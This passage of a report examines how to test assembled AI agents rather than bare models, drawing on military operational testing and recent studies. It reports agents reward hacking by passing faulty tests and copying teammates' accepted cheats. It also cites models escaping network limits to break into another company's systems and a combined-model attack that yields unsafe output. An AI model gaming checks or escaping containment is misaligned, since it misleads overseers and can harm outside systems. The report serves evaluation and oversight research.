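When METR ran the trial, the leading models could solve roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. The trial was closer to an operational test, with experienced users doing their own work to their projects' usual standards. It is strong evidence that benchmarks and expert opinion can mislead people even about whether a tool helps. It is weaker evidence about the gap between models tested alone and assembled agents, because the trial used different tasks from the benchmark and measured time rather than success.

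The result also became outdated quickly. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut working time by 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. For the same reason, 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks, and one participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. METR (2026) nevertheless concluded in a progress report that the newer models materially speed up developers.

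METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by having everyone speed up the same AI training script. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how long the work would take without AI.

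Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. Code review became a bottleneck when firms used AI agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

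Suppose a change takes five hours to write and five to review. An agent that halves the writing time saves 2.5 hours. If the reviewer then needs an extra 1.5 hours to understand the agent's code, the firm saves only one hour. A test of the agent's coding speed would not measure that extra review time.

### What a scaffold adds to the same model

Tools can also make an agent much better than a test of its model would suggest. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested agents that write code for GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The agents used GPT-5.2 or the smaller GPT-5-mini, with and without a programming language designed for this work. Agents with the language wrote code that ran faster, and the advantage persisted despite variation between runs.

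The size of the gain was less stable. With the language and guidance about the hardware's speed limits, GPT-5-mini achieved a speedup factor of 1.56 in one run and 1.22 in a repeat. Its results also varied more than the larger model's when the researchers changed details of the prompt or scaffold.

Software can now design scaffolds. *ADIAS* (2026) compares five methods on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks that agents carry out through text commands. Each method ran its whole design process three times, and one scored zero every time. The table shows the results of the other four as percentages.

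| Design method | Average score | At least one of three runs succeeded | All three runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 54.7 | 89.6 | 23.1 |
| DGM-H | 71.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 |
| AHE | 81.1 | 88.8 | 68.7 |
| ADIAS | 93.3 | 98.5 | 86.6 |

These differences measure the effect of the scaffold alone only if every method used the same model. The columns also show why a single average doesn't suit every purpose. Someone who needs the Meta-Harness agents to work every time can rely on them for 23 percent of the tasks, while someone who can try all three and recognize a success can complete 90 percent. An inability argument has to consider the second person.

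The any-success formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts that at least one AHE run would succeed on 99 percent of tasks. The actual figure was 89 percent, because the runs tended to fail on the same tasks.

Testing a complete agent on too narrow a set of tasks can also mislead. In another comparison, the methods designed agents using only tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it away. Meta-Harness beat a handmade agent 83.3 to 76.7 on new tasks of that kind, but lost to it 59.7 to 70.9 on the full benchmark. AHE lost to the handmade agent on the cleaning tasks and beat it on the full benchmark. Anyone who chose between Meta-Harness and AHE based on the cleaning tasks would have picked the worse one for general use.

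Adding a second agent can help as well. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) tested 12 ways for agents to design software together. The best arrangements beat the baseline on simple, medium and complex designs. Designs improved by nearly one standard deviation more when a different model reviewed them than when the same model did. This is a benefit of assembly, but the second model brings its own abilities, so the result doesn't show what the first model could do with a better scaffold.

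### How much of a gain is noise

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with nothing changed, because small differences early in a run lead it to try a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be chance. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes their work, detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

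*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that ranks the rare diseases a patient might have. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the ranking is finished and so can't affect it. Across 624 patients, the share whose correct disease was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. A reader who didn't know how the system worked could have concluded that one of these agents was harming the diagnosis.

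Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, found much more noise when they tested whether agents do better if they can learn from earlier failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 100 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, twice each, in three setups. In the first, the agent had no shared notes. In the second, it received a summary of earlier failures before it started, and in the third, the software warned it when it was about to repeat a failed action.

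On the first attempt there were no notes yet, so the first and third setups were effectively identical, but the one without notes scored 10 points higher. It alone succeeded on 21 tasks, and the other alone succeeded on 11. When 32 of 100 tasks come out differently, chance typically produces a net gap of about six points, so a 10-point gap isn't extraordinary. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the experiment, the gap was zero. An 18-point gap between the summary and warning setups, which had passed the usual test of statistical significance, became a 3-point gap in the other direction.

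In the first experiment, each of the three setups succeeded on 54 percent of tasks on the second attempt, when the notes could help. On 28 tasks, agents with the summary and agents without notes had both failed the first time. On the second attempt, agents with the summary solved four of these and agents without notes solved eight. The samples are too small to show that the notes did harm, but they show no sign of a benefit.

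Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared this noise with ten published gains from multi-agent designs. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of their confidence interval for the gap between the two equivalent setups. They present the comparison as an illustration, and it shouldn't count as more than that, because the ten results come from only eight papers, which use different models, tasks and measures. The 12-point limit also depends on how many tasks they ran, so a 6-point gain on several thousand tasks could easily be real. In a small trial with airline customers, the same model showed almost no gap between the setups.

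Their sample-size calculation is more widely useful. If two agents attempt the same tasks, it takes about 1,000 tasks to detect a 5-point gain reliably and about 250 to detect a 10-point gain. The retail benchmark has 114 tasks, too few to detect either gain reliably.

They also found a fault that more runs wouldn't fix. In a pilot with the benchmark's standard software, at least 30 percent of trials ended in malformed messages, consistent with a known bug. They wrote replacement software and completed 600 trials without such an error. A tester who hadn't noticed the bug would have attributed those failures to the model, and could have used them as evidence that it couldn't do the tasks.

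### Agents that cheat after a teammate does

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, with results that noise can't explain. Most used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An honest agent would therefore fail the test or report the problem, so passing the test meant cheating, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

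Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put 408 agents in teams of four or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file showing its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. The second and third rounds produced 816 submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

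Comparing 7 percent with 94 percent exaggerates the influence of the teammates. The team instructions had an extra sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before there was any code to see, 133 of the 408 agents cheated. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The 4 percent may be misleading too, because teams with only honest work to show were probably working on problems where agents cheat less anyway.

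Another experiment avoids these difficulties because Vaid planted the teammates' code. When the file contained an accepted cheat, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Each condition had 78 agents, far more than Vaid needed to detect differences this large.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission and that the teammate's code supplies a working method. If so, a teammate can change both an agent's willingness to cheat and its knowledge of how to do it.

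Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 were always honest. The other agents made 9,167 submissions over four rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbors at random, so some of that gap may come from differences between the problems and between the networks. On the second of the experiment's two problems, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions.

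What an agent had seen earlier also affected how often it cheated. Of the agents that solved one problem with an accepted cheat in the file, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty. Of those that had started with an empty file, 32 percent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. A test that starts every agent with a blank memory would miss most of this effect.

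The effect is much larger in some models than in others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

### Which gaps come from assembly

The table shows what the main comparisons held fixed. Only comparisons marked "same" in all three middle columns isolate the effect of what surrounds the model.

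| Comparison | Model | Task | Scoring | Result in the fuller setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: automated tests and maintainers | Same | Same | Changed | 24 points lower |
| Cognition: FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | Same | Changed | Changed | 9 to 27 points lower |
| Becker and colleagues: benchmarks and developers' working time | Varied | Changed | Changed | Slower work, despite good benchmark scores |
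| GPU code with and without a special language | Same | Same | Same | Faster code |
| Kaliyev and Maryanskyy: with and without shared notes | Same | Same | Same | No detectable change |
| Vaid: no accepted cheat and one | Same | Same | Same | Cheating 41 to 77 points higher |

The shortfalls come from studies that also changed the scoring or the task. These shortfalls resemble the part of the weapons gap caused by expert operators and scripted events more than the part caused by bad interfaces. The cleaner comparisons showed a gain in ability, a large change in behavior and one null result. But there are few of them, and researchers usually run such experiments where they expect an effect, so the results can't be averaged into a typical gap.

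Agents have interface problems. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite an analysis of more than 1,600 recorded runs that attributed 37 percent of failures to poor coordination between agents, the largest category. Testing each agent separately would miss these failures. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also cite work by Bedi and colleagues on clinical multi-agent systems, which found a paradox in how the performance of components relates to that of the whole.

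### Incident reports

Reports of real incidents could show whether tests before release predict what agents do afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed failures in their own evaluation programs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the incidents involved cyber capabilities and reflect testing that is still largely ad hoc. Such failures are a reason to trust a program's results less, but they don't measure how far test scores differ from performance in ordinary use.

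An incident with a released agent shows that a test made a wrong prediction only if testers looked for the behavior in a similar agent, with similar tools and permissions, and didn't find it. Investigators therefore need to know what the developer tested before release and what it found. If the developer had seen the behavior and released the agent anyway, the test was right, as it was for most of the serious weapon problems that the Pentagon's operational test office counted in fiscal 2014. If nobody had tested for the behavior, there was no prediction about it.

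A list of incidents, like a list of failed weapons, can't give a failure rate unless the total number of runs is also known. Ten incidents in a thousand runs would suggest a serious fault that a modest test should have caught. If there were ten incidents in a billion runs, a test of a million runs would have had only about a 1 percent chance of producing one.

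## What defence reviewers say about testing AI agents

The Pentagon's manual for the operational testing of AI does not apply to generative AI, the technology behind most of today's agents. Outside researchers have begun to ask how far established test methods would work for agents. They base their answers on documents, interviews and invented scenarios rather than trials.

### What the rules require

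The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which would govern the field test of the fictional Lapwing, also applies to software. It requires an initial operational test for programs on the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's route for buying software in frequent small releases. The test must include representative network operations and cyber defenses. However, new software programs can legally skip the test by using the alternative pathway that Congress ordered in December 2025.

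A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers may examine a model as a separate component, but they must evaluate how it interacts with the rest of the system and with its users, what happens when it makes an error, and any emergent behavior, meaning unexpected behavior that arises from interactions between parts. If a system contains several models, the test plan must cover each model and their combined results.

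Under the manual, testers also share one set of test data with the developers, so that both measure the model consistently. They withhold another set to keep developers from preparing the model for the exact examples it will face. The withheld set can't repeat any example from the other sets, and it has to include unfamiliar conditions. For the Lapwing's drone-recognition software, that might mean recordings of a drone the developers had never seen.

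These procedures suit drone recognition because they focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. They would not cover an agent that the Army might add to read intelligence reports and advise the battery where to park. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, until test procedures for them mature. The operational test office, which issued the manual, would presumably write the update with about half the civilian positions it had before the 2025 cuts.

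The main guidance for developmental testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). According to passages quoted in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), developmental testers should find and diagnose undesired behavior and check that people can switch the system off. On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office that published the guidebook describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, was still writing a separate guidebook for autonomous systems.

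The Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has issued testing frameworks. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), these frameworks supply details that the core software rules lack, such as how to set a passing standard for a system whose output varies. But they are supplementary, so a program office has to know to look for them.

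At least two of these documents, the instruction and the developmental guidebook, were still current on June 24, 2026, when the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed both and showed no replacement for either. The log does not include the AI manual or the AI office's frameworks, so their status is less certain, though Lugo and Davis counted the frameworks among the documents in use in November 2025.

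### What testers assume about a test article

Richard and colleagues give the fullest account of why established methods may not suit agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions about the system being tested that underlie each practice. They also interviewed a dozen people from weapons testing, defense acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They focused on command and control, the work of directing military forces, in which agents might track ships, draft plans or reassign units.

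They identified eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behavior | They can sort possible behavior into groups and test a sample of each | It works out new sequences of actions as it goes |
| Known inputs | They can specify in advance what information the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
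| Fixed connections | They know which tools and other systems it will use | It can gain new tools and helpers after approval |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory can change its behavior while the software stays the same |
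| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed during the test | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | The behavior of the parts is a guide to the behavior of the whole | Agents send each other text that they write during the task |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | It may act faster than an operator can follow |

One of their scenarios shows the trouble with sorting behavior into groups. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that protects the main attacking force. A tester who sorts proposals by type would label both as unit reassignments and might test only the harmless one.

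Richard and colleagues think the weak point is the reasoning that connects test results to a claim about behaviour in the field. Even with a clear claim and plenty of results, testers need an argument for why an agent that behaved well in the test will behave the same way when it has different memories, tools and information. Without that argument, a program can complete every required test and still have little basis for its confidence.

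Weapons can violate some of these assumptions too. The Patriot's clock error grew while its software stayed the same. Agents routinely change in this way because their developers want them to remember. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It mixes its own inferences with observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

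The finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions is less striking because Richard and colleagues were looking for ways an agent's properties violate each one. They did not measure how serious the violations were, and they inferred them from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent. They also chose interviewees through personal contacts and reviewed only public documents. Classified programs, or experienced testers who don't write down everything they do, may already have dealt with some of the problems.

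### Why testing agents separately may not be enough

The most important assumption in predicting how a whole system will behave from its parts is composability, meaning that test results for the parts still hold when the parts are combined. Weapons testers who test a truck's parts, then its subsystems, then the whole truck look mainly for faults in the new connections at each stage and rely on earlier results for the rest.

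Testing parts separately saves a great deal of work, but it is only reliable if each part behaves much the same after assembly as it did alone, or if any change is limited and traceable to a particular connection. Testers also have to know how the parts interact to work out what the whole will do.

A fixed interface helps meet both conditions. Suppose the Lapwing's radar sends the launcher a message with a drone's direction, distance and speed, each within a set range. An engineer can test the launcher with every kind of permitted message, including the extremes, before the radar exists. If the radar follows the specification, its messages will resemble ones the launcher has already handled.

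Agents that work together often have no such specification. One agent writes a summary or an instruction in ordinary language during the task, and another must interpret it. Testers can't collect these messages in advance, because they depend on what the first agent finds and how it words its findings. The second agent may receive text unlike anything in its test, so its earlier score may not apply. Testers also can't calculate what the whole system will do, because the agents' interactions take shape only as it runs. If the agents share a memory, one false entry can change the behavior of all of them at once.

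Richard and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast between AI agents and ordinary components. The specification for an ordinary part can also omit something that matters, as happened with the M16's powder. Developers can also make agents exchange forms with fixed fields, which lets software reject a missing date or an impossible map reference, though it can't check whether a correctly written date is the right one. A specification can cover most of what passes between a radar and a launcher, but much less of what two agents exchange while working out a plan.

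### Four ways an assembly can go wrong

One of the paper's examples is an agent that plans a military campaign using three subagents, one each for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The main agent combines their work into options for the commander. Richard and colleagues use this planner to illustrate what they call joint inconsistency, but it can illustrate all four of the problems they describe.

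Joint inconsistency occurs when each subagent's plan is sound but the combined plan is not. Suppose the commander wants to capture a port. The supply plan delivers fuel on Thursday, the strike plan sends the aircraft on Wednesday, and the intelligence plan photographs the targets on Friday. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict. Human staff might have noticed it while talking to each other, but the main agent has replaced those conversations.

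In propagation, agents trust an error more as they pass it on. The intelligence subagent might report that a bridge is probably intact. The main agent shortens this to "intact", and the supply subagent sends every truck across it. Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

Emergence is behavior that testers can't trace to a single agent. For example, a supply subagent might send fuel wherever strikes are likely, while a strike subagent prefers targets close to fuel. Together they could concentrate the whole campaign on one stretch of coast, although nobody told either to favor it.

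Configuration, the way developers connect the agents, can change the result even if the agents stay the same. A strike subagent that receives the supply plan before starting may propose fewer targets than one that works at the same time as the supply subagent. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which the choice of software framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

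Testing the whole planner would catch some of these problems, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be in any of four relevant states, three agents have 64 (4³) combinations and ten have about a million (4¹⁰). Testers can instead cover every combination of states for each pair of agents, which takes only a few dozen tests for ten agents. This works if most failures involve no more than two agents, but Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated that assumption for systems of this kind.

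They also warn that a test of the whole system may be too noisy to detect what combining its parts adds. They rely on Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's illustrative comparison of published gains with noise. That comparison is weak support for a general rule, but the advice to measure noise first is sound.

### Narrower claims that testers might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim about how an agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims and think testers could support some of them once the methods mature.

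One approach is to test whether an agent works in a defined role under stated conditions. Developers of automated cars already specify the roads, weather and speeds in which a car should work, and test a sample of those conditions. The military could similarly approve an agent only for tracking merchant ships in peacetime. This approach is harder to apply in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions outside those specified.

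Testers could also judge an agent's steps, not just its final answer. A plan that seems sensible may include an unsafe action, such as permanently deleting a record. Reading every log takes a lot of work, so developers often have another AI judge them. Richard and colleagues think such judges are better suited to sorting cases for review than to certifying an agent. In research they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

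Another claim is that a separate program blocks certain actions by checking each action against a rule before it takes effect. A rule might prevent the agent from reassigning any unit within a day of an attack unless a commander approves. Testers can check such a rule without predicting everything the agent might try. The rule also supports an inability argument better than a low test score does, provided that the agent can't get around the checking program. But it protects only against dangers that someone thought to write down, and an order such as "support the main attack" is too vague to turn into a rule.

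Testers can also measure how much an agent's behavior varies when they repeat a task with the same model, tools and starting memory. If its behavior later moves outside that range, the agent has probably changed. To look for the cause, testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the working agent's inputs. If the two respond differently, the working agent's accumulated memory may be responsible.

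Claims about groups of agents are harder to support. Testers could plant known errors in the messages between agents and trace them. They could also attack the assembled system instead of each agent in turn. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment, which did not involve a military system, shows how an argument that a system is incapable of harmful behavior can fail when it relies on separate tests of each model.

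Richard and colleagues also recommend reopening a group's approval whenever an agent joins or leaves. They suggest buying models from several suppliers, because agents built on the same model may fail together. Some evidence can come only from actual use, so they would keep approval under review. Test results would expire under conditions set in advance, and a named authority would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

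### A more favorable review of the guidance

Lugo and Davis reached a more favorable conclusion in June 2026, but on a different question, whether the Pentagon's rules tell a program office what to put in its plans. They invented a program that combines images, radar data and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, then traced it through the planning phase of the software pathway. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional flight-planning program. One of them, who has worked in defense acquisition, rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

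The targeting program had explicit guidance on AI testing and partial guidance on data, cybersecurity, maintenance after release and human oversight. The explicit rating for testing depends on the AI office's supplementary frameworks, so a program office that read only the core rules might plan tests suited to the flight planner, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

The study may understate what the rules cover. Its list of governing documents includes the Pentagon's 2020 instruction on testing but omits the 2024 instruction and the AI manual. Lugo and Davis found no clear triggers for reviewing a model whose performance declines, yet the manual requires programs to set criteria for further testing after fielding. It also requires testers to enable timely detection of changes in the data and to evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. The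 study might have rated maintenance and human oversight higher if it had included the manual. That would help the targeting program, which uses conventional machine learning, but not an agent built on generative AI.

The two reviews are compatible because Lugo and Davis examined the instructions to programs and Richard and colleagues examined the test methods. Rules can clearly require a program to measure an agent's behavior across its operating conditions even if testers have no reliable way to do it. Neither study followed a real program that was trying to use the instructions or methods.

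### Moving into the field in small steps

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, proposed in October 2025 that advanced AI should go through operational testing in stages instead of in one main test. Testers would first examine a model in a controlled setting, and only models that appeared reliable and controllable would advance to operational testing. A model would start operational testing on low-stakes work such as document automation, with few permissions and only unclassified information, and gradually move to more consequential work.

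Testers can also return a model from operational to developmental testing. If it did something worrying in an operational test, they would stop and save the full record of what it had seen and done. They could then run thousands of simulations from that point to learn what it might have done next. Weapons testers can't do this, because they can't restore a battery's soldiers and trucks to the moment before a failure.

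Small steps limit the harm from a wrong prediction but don't make it less likely. An agent with new permissions is a new configuration, so each stage needs its own test. Months of good work on routine documents are weak evidence of how an agent would behave with access to targeting data. Pistillo and Stix propose the sequence but don't report a trial of it.

### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a project to use AI agents in military operations. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).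 The Pentagon says the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", which Richard and colleagues quote as a reason for their study. CDO Magazine quoted Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, calling the network "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the same story described its testing as still to come. No operational test report on Agent Network appears to be public. Neither Richard and colleagues nor Lugo and Davis describe an operational test of any other military agent, although classified tests may exist.

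Stanley also said that human judgment would remain at the center of every targeting decision. The number of options commanders approve won't show whether it does. They may approve nearly everything because the options are good, or because they have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. They did not assess methods for testing human supervision, which they call the largest remaining research gap.

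## How an operational test of an AI agent would be designed

Suppose a developer wants to release Dunlin, a fictional AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. The developer argues that Dunlin can't complete a certain harmful software task because the model inside it fails at the skills the task requires. A weapons tester would want to see the whole agent attempt the task. The plan below is inferred from how the military tests weapons and is not an established method.

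Suppose the task has five steps, each needing a different skill, and testers can tell for certain whether an agent has finished it. The developer gave the model one try at each skill, without tools, and the model succeeded 20 percent of the time on each. The developer multiplies the five chances, gets about one in 3,000, and concludes that the model cannot do the task.

That figure applies to an agent that gets one try per step. If Dunlin can recognize a failed step and make up to ten independent tries at each, its chance of completing a step rises to 89 percent and its chance of finishing the task to 57 percent, with no improvement in the model. The true figure could be much lower if the model fails for the same reason every time. The skill scores don't measure how well the agent recovers from failed steps, so testers have to run the assembled agent.

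### Turning "cannot" into a testable claim

A weapon has a written requirement, such as 75 hours between failures. The claim "Dunlin can't do the task" contains no number, and no finite test could prove it. Testers need a claim that specifies a user, a number of tries and a maximum chance of success, such as "a skilled person with 50 tries has less than a 5 percent chance of completing the task with Dunlin."

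The testers should settle those numbers before the first trial. Otherwise, a developer that sees two successes can argue that two is tolerable. Pistillo and Stix recommend that government agencies define the results they expect from an AI evaluation in advance, and they suggest doing so in the Pentagon's test master plan.

The developer shouldn't choose the limit, and arguably the testers shouldn't either. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which AI systems need independent evaluation. Evaluators would apply those criteria without deciding which risks justify regulation.

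### The test article

The test article is everything that could affect the result: the exact model version, the scaffold's code and instructions, the tools and permissions, the time and computing power allowed for each attempt, and the contents of the agent's memory. Testers should save a copy of it all. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to record what they left out and how that limits the conclusion.

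Testers should try Dunlin both with and without memory from earlier work. A new copy starts with no notes, while one that has worked for a customer for months may have saved methods that help with the task.

Dunlin also searches the web, so testers don't fully control what it reads. Richard and colleagues point out that if an agent's searches change along with the test conditions, testers can't easily tell which change affected the result. Using a saved copy of the web would keep the trials comparable, provided it includes the pages a skilled person would look for.

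The version of the model that customers use has safeguards that may make it refuse the task. A refusal is poor evidence that the model can't do the task, because another wording might get past the safeguards. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have already tested such versions of some companies' models.

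The plan therefore needs at least two test articles. One is Dunlin as the developer will sell it. The other is the strongest version that a resourceful user could plausibly assemble, with refusals removed, useful tools added and a larger computing budget. The precedent for the second is the armed Predator drone, because most of the equipment it added was already in use elsewhere when the Air Force tested the unarmed version.

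### Users and mission profile

Typical troops operate a weapon in its initial operational test because the military wants to know what performance it can rely on. Typical customers should use Dunlin in its test too, to show whether someone with little skill could complete the task. But the inability argument depends mainly on what the most skilled people likely to try could do, so the test should also include people with that much skill. They should have several weeks beforehand to improve Dunlin's instructions and tools on practice versions of the task.

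The law largely keeps a weapon manufacturer's employees out of the initial operational test because they want the weapon to score well. That rule needs changing for an AI agent. Dunlin's developer wants a low score on the harmful task, yet its engineers probably know best how to get a high one. It would make sense to let them help the skilled users, but not score trials or decide when to stop.

The mission profile for typical customers can follow records of real use, with the same mix of long and short jobs. Skilled users need a different profile because someone who intends harm will choose whichever setup works best, so an average across setups is of little use. Most of the skilled users' trials should use the setup that did best in practice, on several different test networks.

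### Scoring rules and conditions for starting

Testers should judge success by what happened on the test network, because the agent's own account may be wrong. They also need a rule for trials that break down, as many did in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's pilot. If a software bug spoiled 18 of 60 Dunlin trials, counting them as failures would make the agent look less capable than it did in the other 42.

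The National Research Council advises weapons testers to report every failure and, if they exclude one from the data, to document why so that others can review the reason. When the task is harmful, the same rule should apply to the agent's successes. A developer may have a good reason to exclude a success, for instance if a tester accidentally gave Dunlin a password, but outsiders should be able to check that reason.

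Testers should also record the furthest step Dunlin reached in every trial, so that near misses are counted. The Council notes that a weapons test may reveal wear on a tire or a gun barrel before anything fails, and that ignoring that wear can hide the start of a problem. Similarly, 60 trials that all stall at the first step support the inability argument better than 60 that stall at the last.

Before the test starts, a human expert should complete the task on the test network to show that it is possible there. Dunlin should complete harmless jobs of similar length on the same network to show that its tools work. Its practice scores should also have stopped rising with additional weeks of elicitation. If any of these conditions isn't met, a score of zero may reflect a bad test.

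The test network must also keep the agent from reaching outside systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent that escapes the network during a test of harmful tasks could do the damage the test was meant to rule out.

### Changes that void the result

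Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should reassess a system when its developer releases an updated version, and shouldn't assume that a finding holds for other users or settings. For an inability argument, some changes matter much more than others. The table compares how changes affect the finding that Dunlin does its ordinary work well enough and the finding that it can't do the harmful task.

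| Change after the test | Voids "works well enough"? | Voids "can't do the task"? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes | Yes |
| New tool | Possibly | Yes |
| Tool removed | Yes, if customers' work needs it | Usually not |
| Stricter filter on requests | Yes, it may block real work | No |
| Memory builds up during use | Possibly | Possibly |
| Price of a try falls by half | No | Yes, users can afford twice as many |
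| Someone publishes a better scaffold | No | Yes, if users can run the model in it |

The last two changes don't alter Dunlin itself, so a configuration record wouldn't reveal them. The approval therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that trigger a new test.

### What 60 failures would show

Suppose skilled users give the strongest version of Dunlin 60 independent tries and every one fails. The highest success rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce 60 straight failures 5 percent of the time:

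(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

The agent's success rate could therefore be as high as 4.9 percent per try. At that rate, the agent would have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.951⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

The test result can't support the claim that 50 tries have less than a 5 percent chance of success. It is consistent both with Dunlin being harmless, with a true success rate of zero, and with Dunlin almost always succeeding for a persistent user. Even an agent that succeeds once in 100 tries would pass this test 55 percent of the time, and it would give someone with 50 tries a 39 percent chance of success.

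More trials help, but the number needed depends on how many tries a user can make. If all *n* trials fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*).

| Trials, all failures | Upper limit for one try | Upper limit for 50 tries | Upper limit for 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
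| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 18% |

To keep the limit below 5 percent, testers need about 58 failed trials for every try a user could make. For 50 tries, they need about 2,920.

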